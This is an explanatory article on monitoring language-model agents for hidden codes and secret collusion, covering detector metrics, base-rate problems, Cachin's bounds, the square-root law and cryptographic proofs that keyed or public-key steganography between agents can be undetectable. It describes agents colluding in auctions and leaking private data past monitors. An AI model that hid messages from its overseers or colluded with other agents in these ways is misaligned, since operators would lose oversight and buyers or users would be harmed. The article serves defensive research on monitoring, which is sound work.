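# Detecting hidden codes between language-model agents: trained monitors and the cryptographic limits of concealment

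## What a coded protocol between agents is and how detectors are scored

Language-model agents are programs in which a large language model (LLM) works on a task by writing messages and calling software tools. Companies run several together or let them deal with other companies' agents. Agents that exchange messages could come to share a *coded protocol*, a convention by which ordinary-looking text carries a second meaning that an outside reader does not see. That second meaning is the *hidden message*. The *monitor* tries to detect it, and may be a person, a program, another model or some mixture.

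Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, gives the example of a procurement platform where competing firms' agents submit bids. Some of the agents agree on who will win each round and at what price, without ever sending a message that says so. They have so little to convey that a convention about how to word a bid, when to submit it or in what order to look things up is enough. If four suppliers collude, naming the next winner takes two bits. The buyer overpays, and the platform's operator, who cannot look inside the suppliers' models, sees well-formed bids.

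People have used similar codes without AI. The US Department of Justice, in *Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices* (1998), alleged that three wireless firms signalled to rivals during a federal auction of radio licences in 1996 and 1997. The auction covered 493 numbered cities and regions, and the firms allegedly made the last three digits of some bids match the number of a market they wanted. Bids often ran to millions of dollars, so changing those digits cost almost nothing. Anyone who thought to compare the bids with the government's list of market numbers could read the code, but a private convention between agents leaves no such list.

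### The prisoners' problem

Most of the theory starts from a story that Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, presented in 1983 and published in 1984. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other only through the warden, who reads every letter, so their letters must look innocent to him and still carry the plan. The warden allows the letters because he hopes to forge or alter one and fool a prisoner into accepting it.

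Simmons had arms control in mind. Anderson recounts in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to determine whether the other's equipment could secretly send the location inside the permitted data.

Here, the prisoners are two agents, one sending and one receiving. The letters are their bids, code reviews or chat messages, and the warden is the monitor. Anderson also borrows an assumption from cryptography, that the warden knows the method in use and only a secret key protects the prisoners. This assumption is cautious for someone designing a code but optimistic for someone trying to catch one, since a real monitor may not know what method to look for.

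The analogy is imperfect in three ways. An auction may have twenty agents, and the monitor does not know which of them, if any, are exchanging hidden messages. A company that runs a model can record its internal calculations, whereas a warden cannot read a prisoner's mind. And agents may not need anything like a wish to deceive, while Simmons's prisoners know that they want to escape. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) make this last point in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, which also introduced the term *secret collusion* for AI agents and tested how well the models of the day could hide messages.

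Motwani and colleagues argue that agents can have an incentive to collude secretly. Suppose an agent's objective is the sum of a primary goal *g*, such as profit, and a term *h* that penalises the agent when the overseer catches it breaking the rules. Collusion raises *g* whether or not it is secret. Open collusion also lowers *h*, while secret collusion leaves *h* the same as under honest behaviour. Secret collusion therefore scores higher than both honest behaviour and open collusion, and any training process that rewards the sum will favour it. Motwani and colleagues also rank honest behaviour above open collusion, which assumes that the penalty outweighs the gain, but the conclusion about secrecy doesn't depend on that assumption. Whether training actually finds such a strategy is an empirical question.

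Motwani and colleagues define secret collusion as collusion through steganography, which hides messages in innocuous-looking traffic. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, use the term more broadly, for any agents that jointly pursue a result their operator did not sanction and hide their cooperation from the monitor. The broader definition is more useful here because agents with a private channel can collude secretly without a code. Researchers also distinguish *instructed* collusion, which an experimenter told the agents to carry out, from *emergent* collusion, which arises without such an instruction.

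### Encryption, steganography, shorthand and silence

A monitor can tell that a message is encrypted without being able to read it, and that is often enough to act on. Simmons's warden would stop the letter. Anderson points out that encrypted traffic between a known drug smuggler and someone not yet under suspicion has obvious implications even if nobody can decipher it. *Steganography* hides the existence of the message, so the monitor finds a readable text and has no reason to look for a second message in it.

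Agents that work on the same task for long enough may develop shorthand, dropping words, inventing abbreviations or settling into a clipped style because it saves effort. Ghanem notes that agents in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward, are well known to invent protocols that outsiders find opaque. Shorthand can defeat oversight even when the agents aren't trying to conceal anything. It often looks far more suspicious than competent steganography, so a monitor that flags strange text will tend to catch shorthand but miss deliberately hidden messages.

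Finally, agents can coordinate without sending messages. Motwani and colleagues cite work by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs came to collude without any explicit channel. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, point to LLM-based pricing agents that set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. If each agent learns only that cutting its price leads the others to cut theirs, there is no hidden message, so a code detector will correctly report nothing even though customers are being overcharged.

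The line between communication and ordinary action is blurry. Rose and colleagues define collusion as requiring communication, but they count observing another agent's past actions as communication, so agents that watch each other's prices could qualify as colluding. The 1996 auction bids are a borderline case because each was both a real offer and a signal.

### Why codes are hard to detect

Suppose a supplier's agent opens its bid with the delivery date in the rounds it is due to win, and with the price otherwise. A monitor that reads one such bid learns nothing, because an honest agent might lead with the date when the job is urgent. What the monitor needs is the *cover distribution*: the probabilities of the messages an honest agent would send in the same situation. A code is detectable to the extent that it shifts those probabilities. The usual measure of the shift is *relative entropy*,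 also called Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

where P is the honest distribution and Q the one the code produces. It is zero exactly when the two are the same. Ghanem describes the colluders' problem as sending as many bits per round as they can while they keep this quantity under some limit.

How much room agents have to hide a code depends on how predictable honest messages are. *Min-entropy* measures this using the most likely message. If that message has probability p, the min-entropy is −log₂ p. A yes-or-no vote in which honest agents choose "yes" nine times in ten has a min-entropy of about 0.15 bits. Agents built on language models write free-form paragraphs, which have much more.

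The monitor also doesn't know the code. If it knew the code and which agents were using it, it would be choosing between two fully specified distributions, one for messages under collusion and one for messages under honesty. It could then compute how much likelier the observed messages are under collusion, and raise an alarm when that ratio passes a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), no other test with the same rate of false alarms misses fewer real cases. Without the code, the monitor has no single distribution for collusion to use in the ratio. Detection is even harder when colluders change their code in response to the detector (an *adaptive adversary*), because a monitor trained on last month's code may be looking for one they no longer use.

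A monitor may also not know which agents are colluding. The evidence may lie only in the relation between agents. For example, supplier A's choice of opening line may seem meaningless until someone notices that suppliers B and C bid high in exactly the rounds where A uses a particular one. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, which is 247 for eight agents and more than a million for twenty. A monitor can use the group that best fits the collusion hypothesis, or average over all the groups. Using the best fit requires a higher detection threshold, because among a million groups some will look suspicious by chance. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best across all group sizes and signal strengths, and they think it likely that none exists.

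### What a monitor has to work with

How bad all this is depends on what the monitor can get at.

| Access | What it adds | Who tends to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The text itself, if the code is in the text | The operator of the platform |
| Tool calls and timing | Signals that never appear in the text | The operator, often only in part |
| Receivers' actions | Whether one agent's wording predicts what another does next | Anyone who can link messages to outcomes |
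| Model internals | The numbers a model computes while it writes | Only the party that runs the model |
| Control of the channel | The chance to reword, delay or block messages | Whoever carries the messages |

Model internals give a monitor the most information, and the *activation probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal numerical states, is the standard tool for reading them. But rival firms sharing a marketplace won't open their models to each other. Ghanem treats this as the normal case and assumes a monitor that sees messages, tool calls and timing, possibly for only some of the agents.

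The last row of the table distinguishes a *passive* monitor, which only observes, from an *active* one, which may change or block messages. Motwani and colleagues also classify monitors by whether they have access to the agents' internal states, which gives four kinds. The weakest can only read the channels, while the strongest can read and write both the channels and the internal states.

American postal censors practiced active monitoring in the Second World War. They shifted the hands of watches sent by mail, replaced loose stamps and reworded telegrams. Anderson tells of one who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" and drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The change kept the plain meaning but destroyed a hidden one, and the reply gave the correspondents away because an honest recipient would have had no reason to ask. Active monitoring also interferes with telegrams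 that have no hidden meaning.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each episode (one complete run of a task, such as one auction) a score meant to be higher when agents collude. Researchers most often measure its quality with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen colluding episode scores above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

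The AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to running one. An operator has to pick a threshold, which determines both the false-alarm rate (the share of honest episodes flagged) and the *recall* (the share of colluding episodes flagged). The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies, and the AUROC is the area under it. The part of the plot where the false-alarm rate is at most 1% has a width of 0.01, so it can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A detector could therefore have an AUROC of 0.99 and catch no colluding episodes at false-alarm rates of 1% or below, the only range where an operator would want to use it.

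The gap is less extreme in real detectors, but still large. Mohsin and Rahman report *recall at 1% false alarms*, the share of collusion attempts caught when the threshold is set so that at most one honest episode in a hundred raises an alarm. One detector they trained to spot collusion in simulated committees had an AUROC of 0.78 but a recall of 0.06. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that combined language-model agents' activations with their observable behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one test set, but caught only 64% of cases under a 5% limit on false alarms.

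Measuring a low false-alarm rate also takes many honest episodes. Mohsin and Rahman point out that with 80 honest episodes, a single false alarm already puts the rate above 1%. They used 1,900, so 1% meant 19 false alarms. To be 95% confident that a detector's true rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 honest episodes with no false alarms. For a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000.

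An operator might well need a rate that low, because collusion may be rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the problem for software that looks for break-ins to computer systems. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is

P(collusion | alarm) = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f],

where π is the share of episodes with collusion, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Assume, for the sake of the arithmetic, that agents collude in 1 episode out of 10,000, and that the detector has 90% recall at 1% false alarms, which would be an excellent result by current standards. In a million episodes there are 100 cases of collusion, and the detector catches 90. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest episodes, which is 9,999. Of 10,089 alarms, 90 are real: 0.89%, or about 1 in 112.

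Better recall barely helps, because even if a detector caught all 100 cases, about 99 in 100 of its alarms would still be false. Lowering the false-alarm rate does help. At a rate of 0.1%, about 1 alarm in 12 is real, but the rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 for half of all alarms to be real. Axelsson reached a similar conclusion about detecting computer break-ins, and expected that a security officer facing mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them.

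Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how the attack rate affects detectors for a related problem, agents that an attacker has taken over through planted instructions. In the eleven evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. When they recalculated for a 2% attack rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the proportion of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved the share of alerts that were true between 3.9% and 11.7%.

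In the worked example, alarms are wrong 111 times out of 112, but an alarm still multiplies the odds of collusion by 90 and narrows a million episodes to about ten thousand worth checking again. If a second check were equally good and made its mistakes independently of the first, an episode flagged by both would have roughly a 45% chance of being real collusion. Such independence is unlikely, though, because an honest episode that triggered the first detector probably did so by looking like collusion, and it may well trigger the second for the same reason.

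## Proofs about a monitor that reads every message

The proofs in this section assume a monitor that reads every message, has unlimited computing power, and often knows the cover distribution exactly. Any limit proved for this monitor also applies to a weaker one that reads the same messages.

### A bound on every test

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the monitor's task as a statistical test. The sending agent is in one of two modes. In honest mode its messages follow the cover distribution P, and in active mode they carry hidden information for the receiver and follow another distribution, Q. The monitor knows both distributions and everything about the code except the agents' secret key, and it has to decide which mode produced the messages.

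A verdict is a function of the message, since a message goes in and "honest" or "active" comes out. By a standard lemma, applying a function to two random quantities cannot increase the relative entropy between them, so the verdicts in the two modes can differ no more than the messages did. Let f again be the false-alarm rate, and m the probability that the monitor misses an active sender. Then

f log₂ [f / (1 − m)] + (1 − f) log₂ [(1 − f) / m] ≤ D(P‖Q).

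The inequality holds however the monitor reaches its verdict, whether the monitor is a person following a checklist or a language model with unlimited time to think.

Suppose a code shifts the distribution by 0.01 nats (about 0.0144 bits) per message, where a nat is the unit of relative entropy under natural logarithms. On a single message, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most about 3% of active senders, compared with 1% for flagging messages at random. If the operator allows no false alarms, the monitor misses at least 99% of active senders.

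More messages make detection easier because relative entropy adds up over independent messages. With 1% false alarms and 10% misses, the left side of the inequality is 2.22 nats, so the monitor needs at least 223 messages. The best test usually needs more than this minimum. If each message contributes only a little evidence, a normal approximation gives about 650 messages, or about 1,250 if the operator wants one false alarm in 10,000.

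If the false-alarm rate stays fixed, the best test's miss rate falls exponentially as messages accumulate, and the relative entropy per message sets the rate. A monitor that knows P and Q will therefore eventually catch any code that shifts the distribution by a constant amount. Cachin's version of this result assumes that the messages are independent and that the sender uses the code in all of them or in none. Colluding suppliers could instead use their code in a random tenth of their messages. The relative entropy per message would then fall by a factor of about a hundred, because it grows with the square of a small shift, and the minimum number of messages needed for detection would rise from 223 to more than 22,000.

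### Perfect security

When P and Q are identical, the relative entropy is zero and the monitor accuses active senders exactly as often as honest ones. Cachin calls this *perfect security*. In the simplest example, the agents encrypt their message with a one-time pad, a secret random key that is as long as the message and used only once. The encrypted message is a string of uniformly random bits, so if honest agents also send uniformly random bits, the monitor cannot distinguish the two.

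Cachin recognized that the example is weak because no warden would let prisoners exchange random strings. The value of the theory therefore depends on how well the assumed cover distribution fits real messages.

Later proofs covered more realistic messages. Wang and Moulin (2008), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, worked out how much a sender can hide perfectly when the cover is a series of independent draws from one distribution. Ryabko and Ryabko (2008), in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, allowed each symbol to depend on a limited number of earlier ones. In their construction, the number of hidden bits approaches the cover's Shannon entropy, the average unpredictability of honest messages, so nearly all the randomness in honest messages can carry hidden ones. They also proved that the hider needs some assumptions about the source of the messages, because hiding without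 any runs into computational limits.

Language models don't fit either description, because a word can depend on anything earlier in the text. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) gave what they believe is the first method that guarantees perfect security for any cover distribution, provided the hider knows that distribution. Their main theorem is that a code is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a *coupling*, a rule for pairing the outcomes of two distributions without changing how often each outcome occurs. Here it pairs encrypted hidden messages with ordinary texts. The receiver can use the pairing to work backwards from the text. A monitor that sees only the texts sees each one exactly as often as it would from an honest sender.

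They tested the method on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and on models that generate speech and images. The measured relative entropy was no larger than the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic. Three earlier methods, which aimed at near-perfect security, produced values many orders of magnitude higher. At its most thorough setting, the new method also hid more data per unit of text, speech or image than the earlier ones. They estimated that 30 seconds of synthetic voicemail could hide 225 kilobytes. Finding the most efficient coupling is computationally intractable in general, but that doesn't help the monitor, because the approximations they used reduce efficiency without reducing security.

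Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that statistical detection may have little value within Cachin's model. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, but the theorem applies regardless of which model writes the text. The theorem assumes that the monitor is passive and that messages arrive unaltered.

### The square-root law

A hider can achieve perfect security only by knowing the cover distribution, according to the survey *Information Forensics and Security* (2023). If the hider knows it only roughly, the messages deviate somewhat from that distribution. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, describes the *square-root law* that then applies, under which the amount a hider can safely hide grows only with the square root of the space available. Researchers conjectured the law in 2005, after experiments, and first proved a version of it in 2006.

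The simplest version of the proof is mostly counting. Suppose bids contain many small choices between two equivalent wordings, and honest agents pick the first wording half the time, each choice independent of the others. A code changes some of these choices so that the first wording appears 60% of the time among them. Over 10,000 choices, an honest agent uses the first wording about 5,000 times, with a standard deviation of 50. If the code affects 500 choices, it raises the expected count by 50, an increase that could easily occur by chance. With a million choices the standard deviation is 500, so the code can affect 5,000 choices at the same risk of detection. A hundred times as much text can therefore hide only ten times as much code. If the agents instead kept coding one choice in twenty, they would affect 50,000 of the million and raise the expected count by 5,000, or ten standard deviations.

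In general, suppose the code affects k of n choices. If k grows faster than √n, the shift in the count outgrows the noise, so counting alone will eventually expose the code. If k grows more slowly than √n, Cachin's inequality rules out every detector, because the total relative entropy shrinks towards zero. The relative entropy is proportional to (k/n)² per choice, and therefore to k²/n over n choices.

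The four colluding suppliers need two bits to name each winner, so their hidden message grows in proportion to the number of auctions. Under this law, a monitor that knows how honest suppliers write will eventually catch them, unless they keep finding more room to hide information in each bid. How soon it catches them also depends on a constant that, according to Ker, takes a great deal of effort to estimate for real images.

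Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, measured how well four methods detected hidden messages and found results close to the law. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, extended the proof to covers in which each element depends only on the one before, as long as the code's changes are independent of one another. Neither condition holds for an agent writing a paragraph, where a change to one word affects the words that follow.

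A more basic objection is that the law doesn't hold in every model of hiding. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking it "with a pinch of salt", because in other models the amount that can be hidden safely grows in direct proportion to the cover. It attributes the difference to disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) identifies a case where the law fails, in which the sender can write the cover instead of altering an existing one. A language-model agent writes its own cover. The law is therefore a reasonable guide to agents that improvise a code and use it heavily, but it doesn't limit software that can reproduce the honest distribution exactly.

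### What a perfect match can hide

An operator might also use a monitor to certify that an agent has leaked nothing. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) studies a personal assistant that runs on a user's device, can read private files such as health records, and passes routine tasks to an agent in the cloud. A monitor on the device's boundary reads everything that goes out. It is given the frequency of each private fact, the way an honest sender would write in each case, the attacks to suspect, and the exact distribution of the messages actually sent. It lacks only the private fact behind each message, because supplying that would itself disclose the record.

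Pandey and colleagues prove that this monitor generally cannot determine how much the messages reveal. They measure leakage by mutual information, the number of bits by which a message reduces a reader's uncertainty about the private fact, on average. Suppose the private fact is the result of a fair coin toss, and the agent answers "yes" two-thirds of the time. Its answers may be unrelated to the coin. But an agent that always answers "yes" on heads and one time in three on tails also answers "yes" two-thirds of the time overall. Its answers reveal an average of 0.459 bits each about the coin. Any leakage from zero to 0.459 bits is consistent with what the monitor sees. Watching longer doesn't narrow this range if the rounds are independent, because the monitor already knows the frequencies exactly. The monitor can determine the leakage only if the private fact or the message never varies.

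A monitor that knows what the task required can also miss a leak. In the main example, an agent reads incident reports and sends each one down one of 16 equally likely routes. Each report also contains a private bit unrelated to routing. The agent's message names the route and includes one extra bit, which an honest sender sets at random and a leaking sender sets equal to the private bit. Both senders route every incident correctly, and the extra bit is 1 half the time in both cases. A monitor that knows the correct route for every incident therefore cannot tell the two senders apart, although the honest sender's message reveals 4 bits about the report and the leaking sender's reveals 5. In general, a monitor with this knowledge can determine the total leakage only if, for every possible task, either the message or the rest of the private information is fully predictable.

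Repeated leaks are easier to detect, because the sender has to match the honest distribution of the whole series of messages, which is harder than matching each message separately. For example, if a sender encodes the same unchanging diagnosis every day, a monitor that knows the code will notice the repetition within a few rounds, but it can't use this method to catch a sender that leaks the diagnosis only once.

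Pandey and colleagues also ran a version of the routing task with 64 synthetic reports and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model. A modified sender used the private bit to choose which of the model's ordinary responses to send. Someone who knew the code could recover the bit in all 8,192 test rounds. The modified sender routed 98.60% of incidents correctly and the honest one 98.90%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Another sender, designed to keep the distribution of messages for each route unchanged, leaked the bit in 97.7% of rounds. The monitors' AUROCs were as follows.

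| Monitor | Messages per score | Sender that shifts the distribution | Sender designed to preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the text | 1 | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Character patterns | 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| How improbable the model finds the text | 1 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| Knows the selection rule | 1 | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Knows the selection rule | 16 | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| Knows the code and the true private bit | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

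The generic monitors did no better than chance. The monitor that knew the selection rule ranked groups of 16 messages well, but at the threshold Pandey and colleagues set in advance, it caught only 56% of the leaking groups and falsely flagged one of 64 honest groups. It could also compute how likely each message was under each of the 64 possible reports, which a deployed monitor could rarely do.

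The same monitor was already close to the best possible on single messages. The honest model had been told not to mention private details, but 18.8% of its messages stated at least one. Pandey and colleagues prove that, when the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the selecting sender shifts the distribution of messages in proportion to how much honest messages already depend on that bit. The shift here was v = 0.189, where v is the largest difference, over all sets of messages, between the two senders' probabilities of producing a message in the set. No monitor of single messages can therefore have an AUROC above 1/2 + v − v²/2, which is 0.671.

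Training honest agents to be more discreet improves privacy, but it also removes the signal that a defender could use to detect a selecting sender. If honest messages carried no trace of the private bit, this kind of leak would not change the distribution of messages for each task.

As the last row of the table shows, an operator that runs the sending agent has a better option, which is to record the agent's private inputs alongside its messages and test whether the two are related. This works against both of these senders but fails if the agents share fresh secret key bits for every message. The alternative is to restrict messages to a fixed format with no room for the extra bit. The experiment used one small model on one synthetic task, so its recovery rates and AUROCs may not hold in other settings. Pandey and colleagues proved the limits on what the monitor can conclude for senders in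 general, so those limits still apply.

### When nobody knows the honest distribution

Cachin's monitor is given the cover distribution. For language-model agents, that distribution depends on the model and its version, the instructions, the documents the agent has read and the conversation so far. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) argues that classical detection cannot apply to the reasoning that language models write out, because that reasoning has no reference distribution.

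Even a small error in the monitor's estimate can make it accuse an honest agent. In the example with two wordings, the agents that coded one choice in twenty used the first wording 505,000 times in a million. So would an honest agent that used it 50.5% of the time. A monitor that assumes exactly 50% will almost certainly accuse that honest agent. If it tolerates half a percentage point of error to avoid this, the colluders can hide within that tolerance indefinitely. Similarly, according to *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026), a model can hide large amounts of information while its outputs change no more than they typically do after ordinary fine-tuning (further training on specialised data).

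The monitor can recover much of its detection power by collecting honest messages. With another million choices known to be honest and made in the same circumstances, the coded agents would still stand out by about seven standard deviations. In practice, the hard part is finding messages that meet both conditions. In *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010), Ker showed that a parallel to the square-root law holds even when the monitor has imperfect knowledge of the cover.

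Hiders lack the same knowledge. In 2009, Filler, Ker and Fridrich thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build a perfectly secure system for complex covers such as digital media. In Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*, Cachin calls a perfect simulation of human writing "not feasible", and Fridrich says the same of photographs and other human-made content. But when honest messages come from a language model, the software that runs the model can read the probability of every next word. This gives the hider the missing knowledge, while a monitor at another company still lacks it.

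That advantage belongs to whoever controls the software that turns the model's probabilities into words. The methods that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues and Pandey and colleagues tested both work at that step, so they model a tampered system better than they model an agent that decides to hide something through its choice of words. Such an agent cannot exactly control how often it uses each phrase, so it is more likely to leave a shift that builds up over many messages.

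Even exact control guarantees only that a message is typical of the model that wrote it. As Fridrich told Quanta Magazine, "Everything depends on what will be typical." If most suppliers on a platform submit bids from a template, an agent that writes a fresh paragraph each time will stand out, even if it follows its own model's probabilities exactly. A platform operator that runs the agents itself can compute those probabilities from the same model and instructions, which puts it in nearly the position of Cachin's warden. When the agents belong to rival firms, the monitor has to estimate the probabilities from past bids, and the estimate goes out of date whenever a supplier changes its model.

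## Proofs that rest on cryptographic keys and hard problems

A one-time pad gives the hider perfect security but uses up a fresh key bit for every hidden bit. Cryptographers avoid the need for such long keys by assuming a weaker monitor, one that reads everything but has only a realistic amount of computing power. Against that monitor, agents can hide almost any amount with one short key, and some schemes don't need a shared key at all. However, the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, which nobody has proved.

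### Computational indistinguishability

Two sources of messages are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient program can tell them apart, except by a margin too small to matter. Take any program A that reads messages and outputs 1 for "suspicious" and 0 otherwise. Its *advantage* is

|Pr[A(coded) = 1] − Pr[A(honest) = 1]|,

which is the gap between its recall and its false-alarm rate. Under the standard definition, which *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) also uses, a scheme is secure if every polynomial-time program has a negligible advantage. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length λ. A negligible advantage eventually falls below 1/λ, 1/λ² and every other inverse power of λ. A longer key therefore costs the agents little and the monitor a great deal. Trying every 128-bit key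 at a billion billion keys per second would take about 11 trillion years.

If no efficient detector's recall can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than ε, no efficient detector can have an AUROC above 1/2 + ε. If ε is one billionth, an experimenter would need roughly a billion billion episodes to notice that the detector was doing better than chance.

This is a much weaker requirement than Cachin's. A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random key into a long string that looks like coin flips. From a 128-bit key it might produce a million bits. It can output at most 2¹²⁸ different strings, a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length. A monitor with unlimited computing power could list every possible output and catch every use of the generator with almost no false alarms. The relative entropy between real coin flips and the generator's output is infinite,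 so Cachin's bound gives the hider no protection, and the hider depends entirely on the monitor's limited computing time.

Watching for longer doesn't help either, because a negligible advantage stays negligible when multiplied by any number of messages that an efficient monitor could read. This differs from the square-root law, where small shifts add up over many messages.

### Hiding with a shared key

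Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) proved in *Provably Secure Steganography* that if one-way functions exist, two parties with a shared secret key can hide messages so that no efficient monitor can detect them. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a candidate, because it is quick and nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product.

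The monitor in this setting has limited computing time but is otherwise strong. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) gives the current version for language models, in which the monitor knows the full scheme, the model and the program that splits text into units, and lacks only the shared key. The monitor may even choose the hidden message. This matters because hidden messages between colluding agents are often easy to guess. For example, a procurement platform might correctly suspect that any message would name one of four suppliers. The theorem applies even if the platform knows the message would be "supplier 3" and only wants to find out whether anyone is sending it.

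The proof is a *reduction*, which converts any efficient detector that works against the scheme into a program that breaks the underlying cryptography. A vendor who promises a text classifier that catches every possible code is therefore also promising to break that cryptography. Catching the codes agents actually use doesn't require this, because agents don't have to use a code this secure.

A later version of the paper, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, added the converse result that secure steganography requires both one-way functions and the ability to sample honest messages. One-way functions are required only when agents want to hide more bits than their key contains. Up to that limit, agents can use a one-time pad, which does not depend on any hard problem.

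*Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) shows how to hide an arbitrary message in a model's response so that no efficient program without the key can distinguish the response from the original model's. The method extends work by Christ, Gunn and Zamir on undetectable watermarks, which let a company recognize its own model's text. The hidden message cannot noticeably lower the quality of the writing, because an efficient test of quality would then detect it. For the same reason, a monitor without the key cannot detect the message by looking for stilted phrasing or unlikely words.

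Schemes differ in what the receiver needs. In the list-decoding scheme, sender and receiver both need access to the same model's probabilities so that they match messages to words in the same way. Two copies of an open-weight model with the same instructions and history could do this, but agents from rival suppliers, each with its own confidential instructions, usually could not.

### Hiding between agents that share no secret

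Agents from different companies may have had no chance to agree on a secret key. Public-key cryptography solves the same problem for people visiting a bank's website for the first time. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a matching private key that decrypts it. In *Public-Key Steganography*, von Ahn and Hopper (2004) gave the first provably secure protocols for sending hidden messages using public keys, so the parties don't need to have exchanged a secret beforehand.

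A monitor with unlimited computing power would defeat any such protocol. The receiver's only advantage over the monitor is a private key that it generated itself, and an unlimited monitor could find that key by testing every possible private key against the public key. Von Ahn and Hopper therefore had to rely on computational assumptions.

Publishing a key can look suspicious, because an honest procurement agent has no obvious reason to post one. Von Ahn and Hopper also gave a protocol for *steganographic key exchange*, in which two parties agree on a shared key through messages that look innocent. They proved another of their protocols secure against a monitor that can submit its own texts and learn how the receiver decodes them. That proof uses the random oracle model, an idealization that treats a scrambling function as perfectly random.

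Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University extended these results to conversations between AI agents. Their paper, *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange*, was accepted at FOCS 2026, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. They consider two agents run by different organizations and a passive monitor that reads the whole conversation. The monitor has full access to both models, the hidden protocol, and each agent's private context (its instructions and documents), but not to the random choices each agent makes as it writes.

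Vaikuntanathan and Zamir prove that, under suitable hardness assumptions, two agents with no shared secret can agree on a key and then hold a hidden conversation, while an efficient monitor of this kind cannot tell the transcript from an honest one. Neither agent needs to know the other's private context. Their messages can be short, and each can depend on everything that came before.

The theorem requires little unpredictability in the messages. Enough of them must have a min-entropy above some constant, such as half a bit. A message has half a bit if its most likely wording has a probability of about 71%. Earlier schemes for parties without a shared key needed the min-entropy of each message to grow with the length of the cryptographic key, a requirement that long paragraphs meet more easily than short replies like "Tuesday works". Vaikuntanathan and Zamir show that agents who start with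 a secret key unique to the conversation can use nearly all the unpredictability in their messages to carry hidden messages.

Some bits hidden in short, fairly predictable messages arrive wrong, and a single wrong bit ruins an ordinary key exchange. Engineers usually deal with errors by adding redundancy, but a monitor can test for that pattern. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) describes codes that hide the redundancy. Their output looks random to any efficient program without the secret key, while someone with the key can decode it even after errors. But the agents don't have a key yet, and if they used a code that anyone could decode, the monitor could decode it too.

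Vaikuntanathan and Zamir instead define a key exchange whose messages look random and which tolerates a constant rate of errors. They give several constructions and prove that more naive variants are either impossible or open to efficient attack. This matters to a defender because two agents that improvised a similar scheme would probably choose one of the variants that fail.

The theorem shows that knowing the honest probability of every message, which an operator can compute if it runs both agents, doesn't help an efficient monitor detect this kind of protocol. The proofs about unlimited monitors had left open the possibility that it would. Similarly, Pandey and colleagues' test for a relation between private inputs and messages fails when agents share fresh secret bits, and Vaikuntanathan and Zamir prove that agents could create such bits through messages the operator can see.

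The theorem doesn't cover a monitor that alters messages, reads the models' internal calculations, or records the random numbers the agents use to write messages and reruns the agents to check their output. It is also asymptotic, so an operator can't use it to calculate how many messages a real pair of agents would need.

### What concealment requires

The conditions of these theorems are as useful to a defender as their conclusions, because a hider that fails to meet any one condition loses the guarantee.

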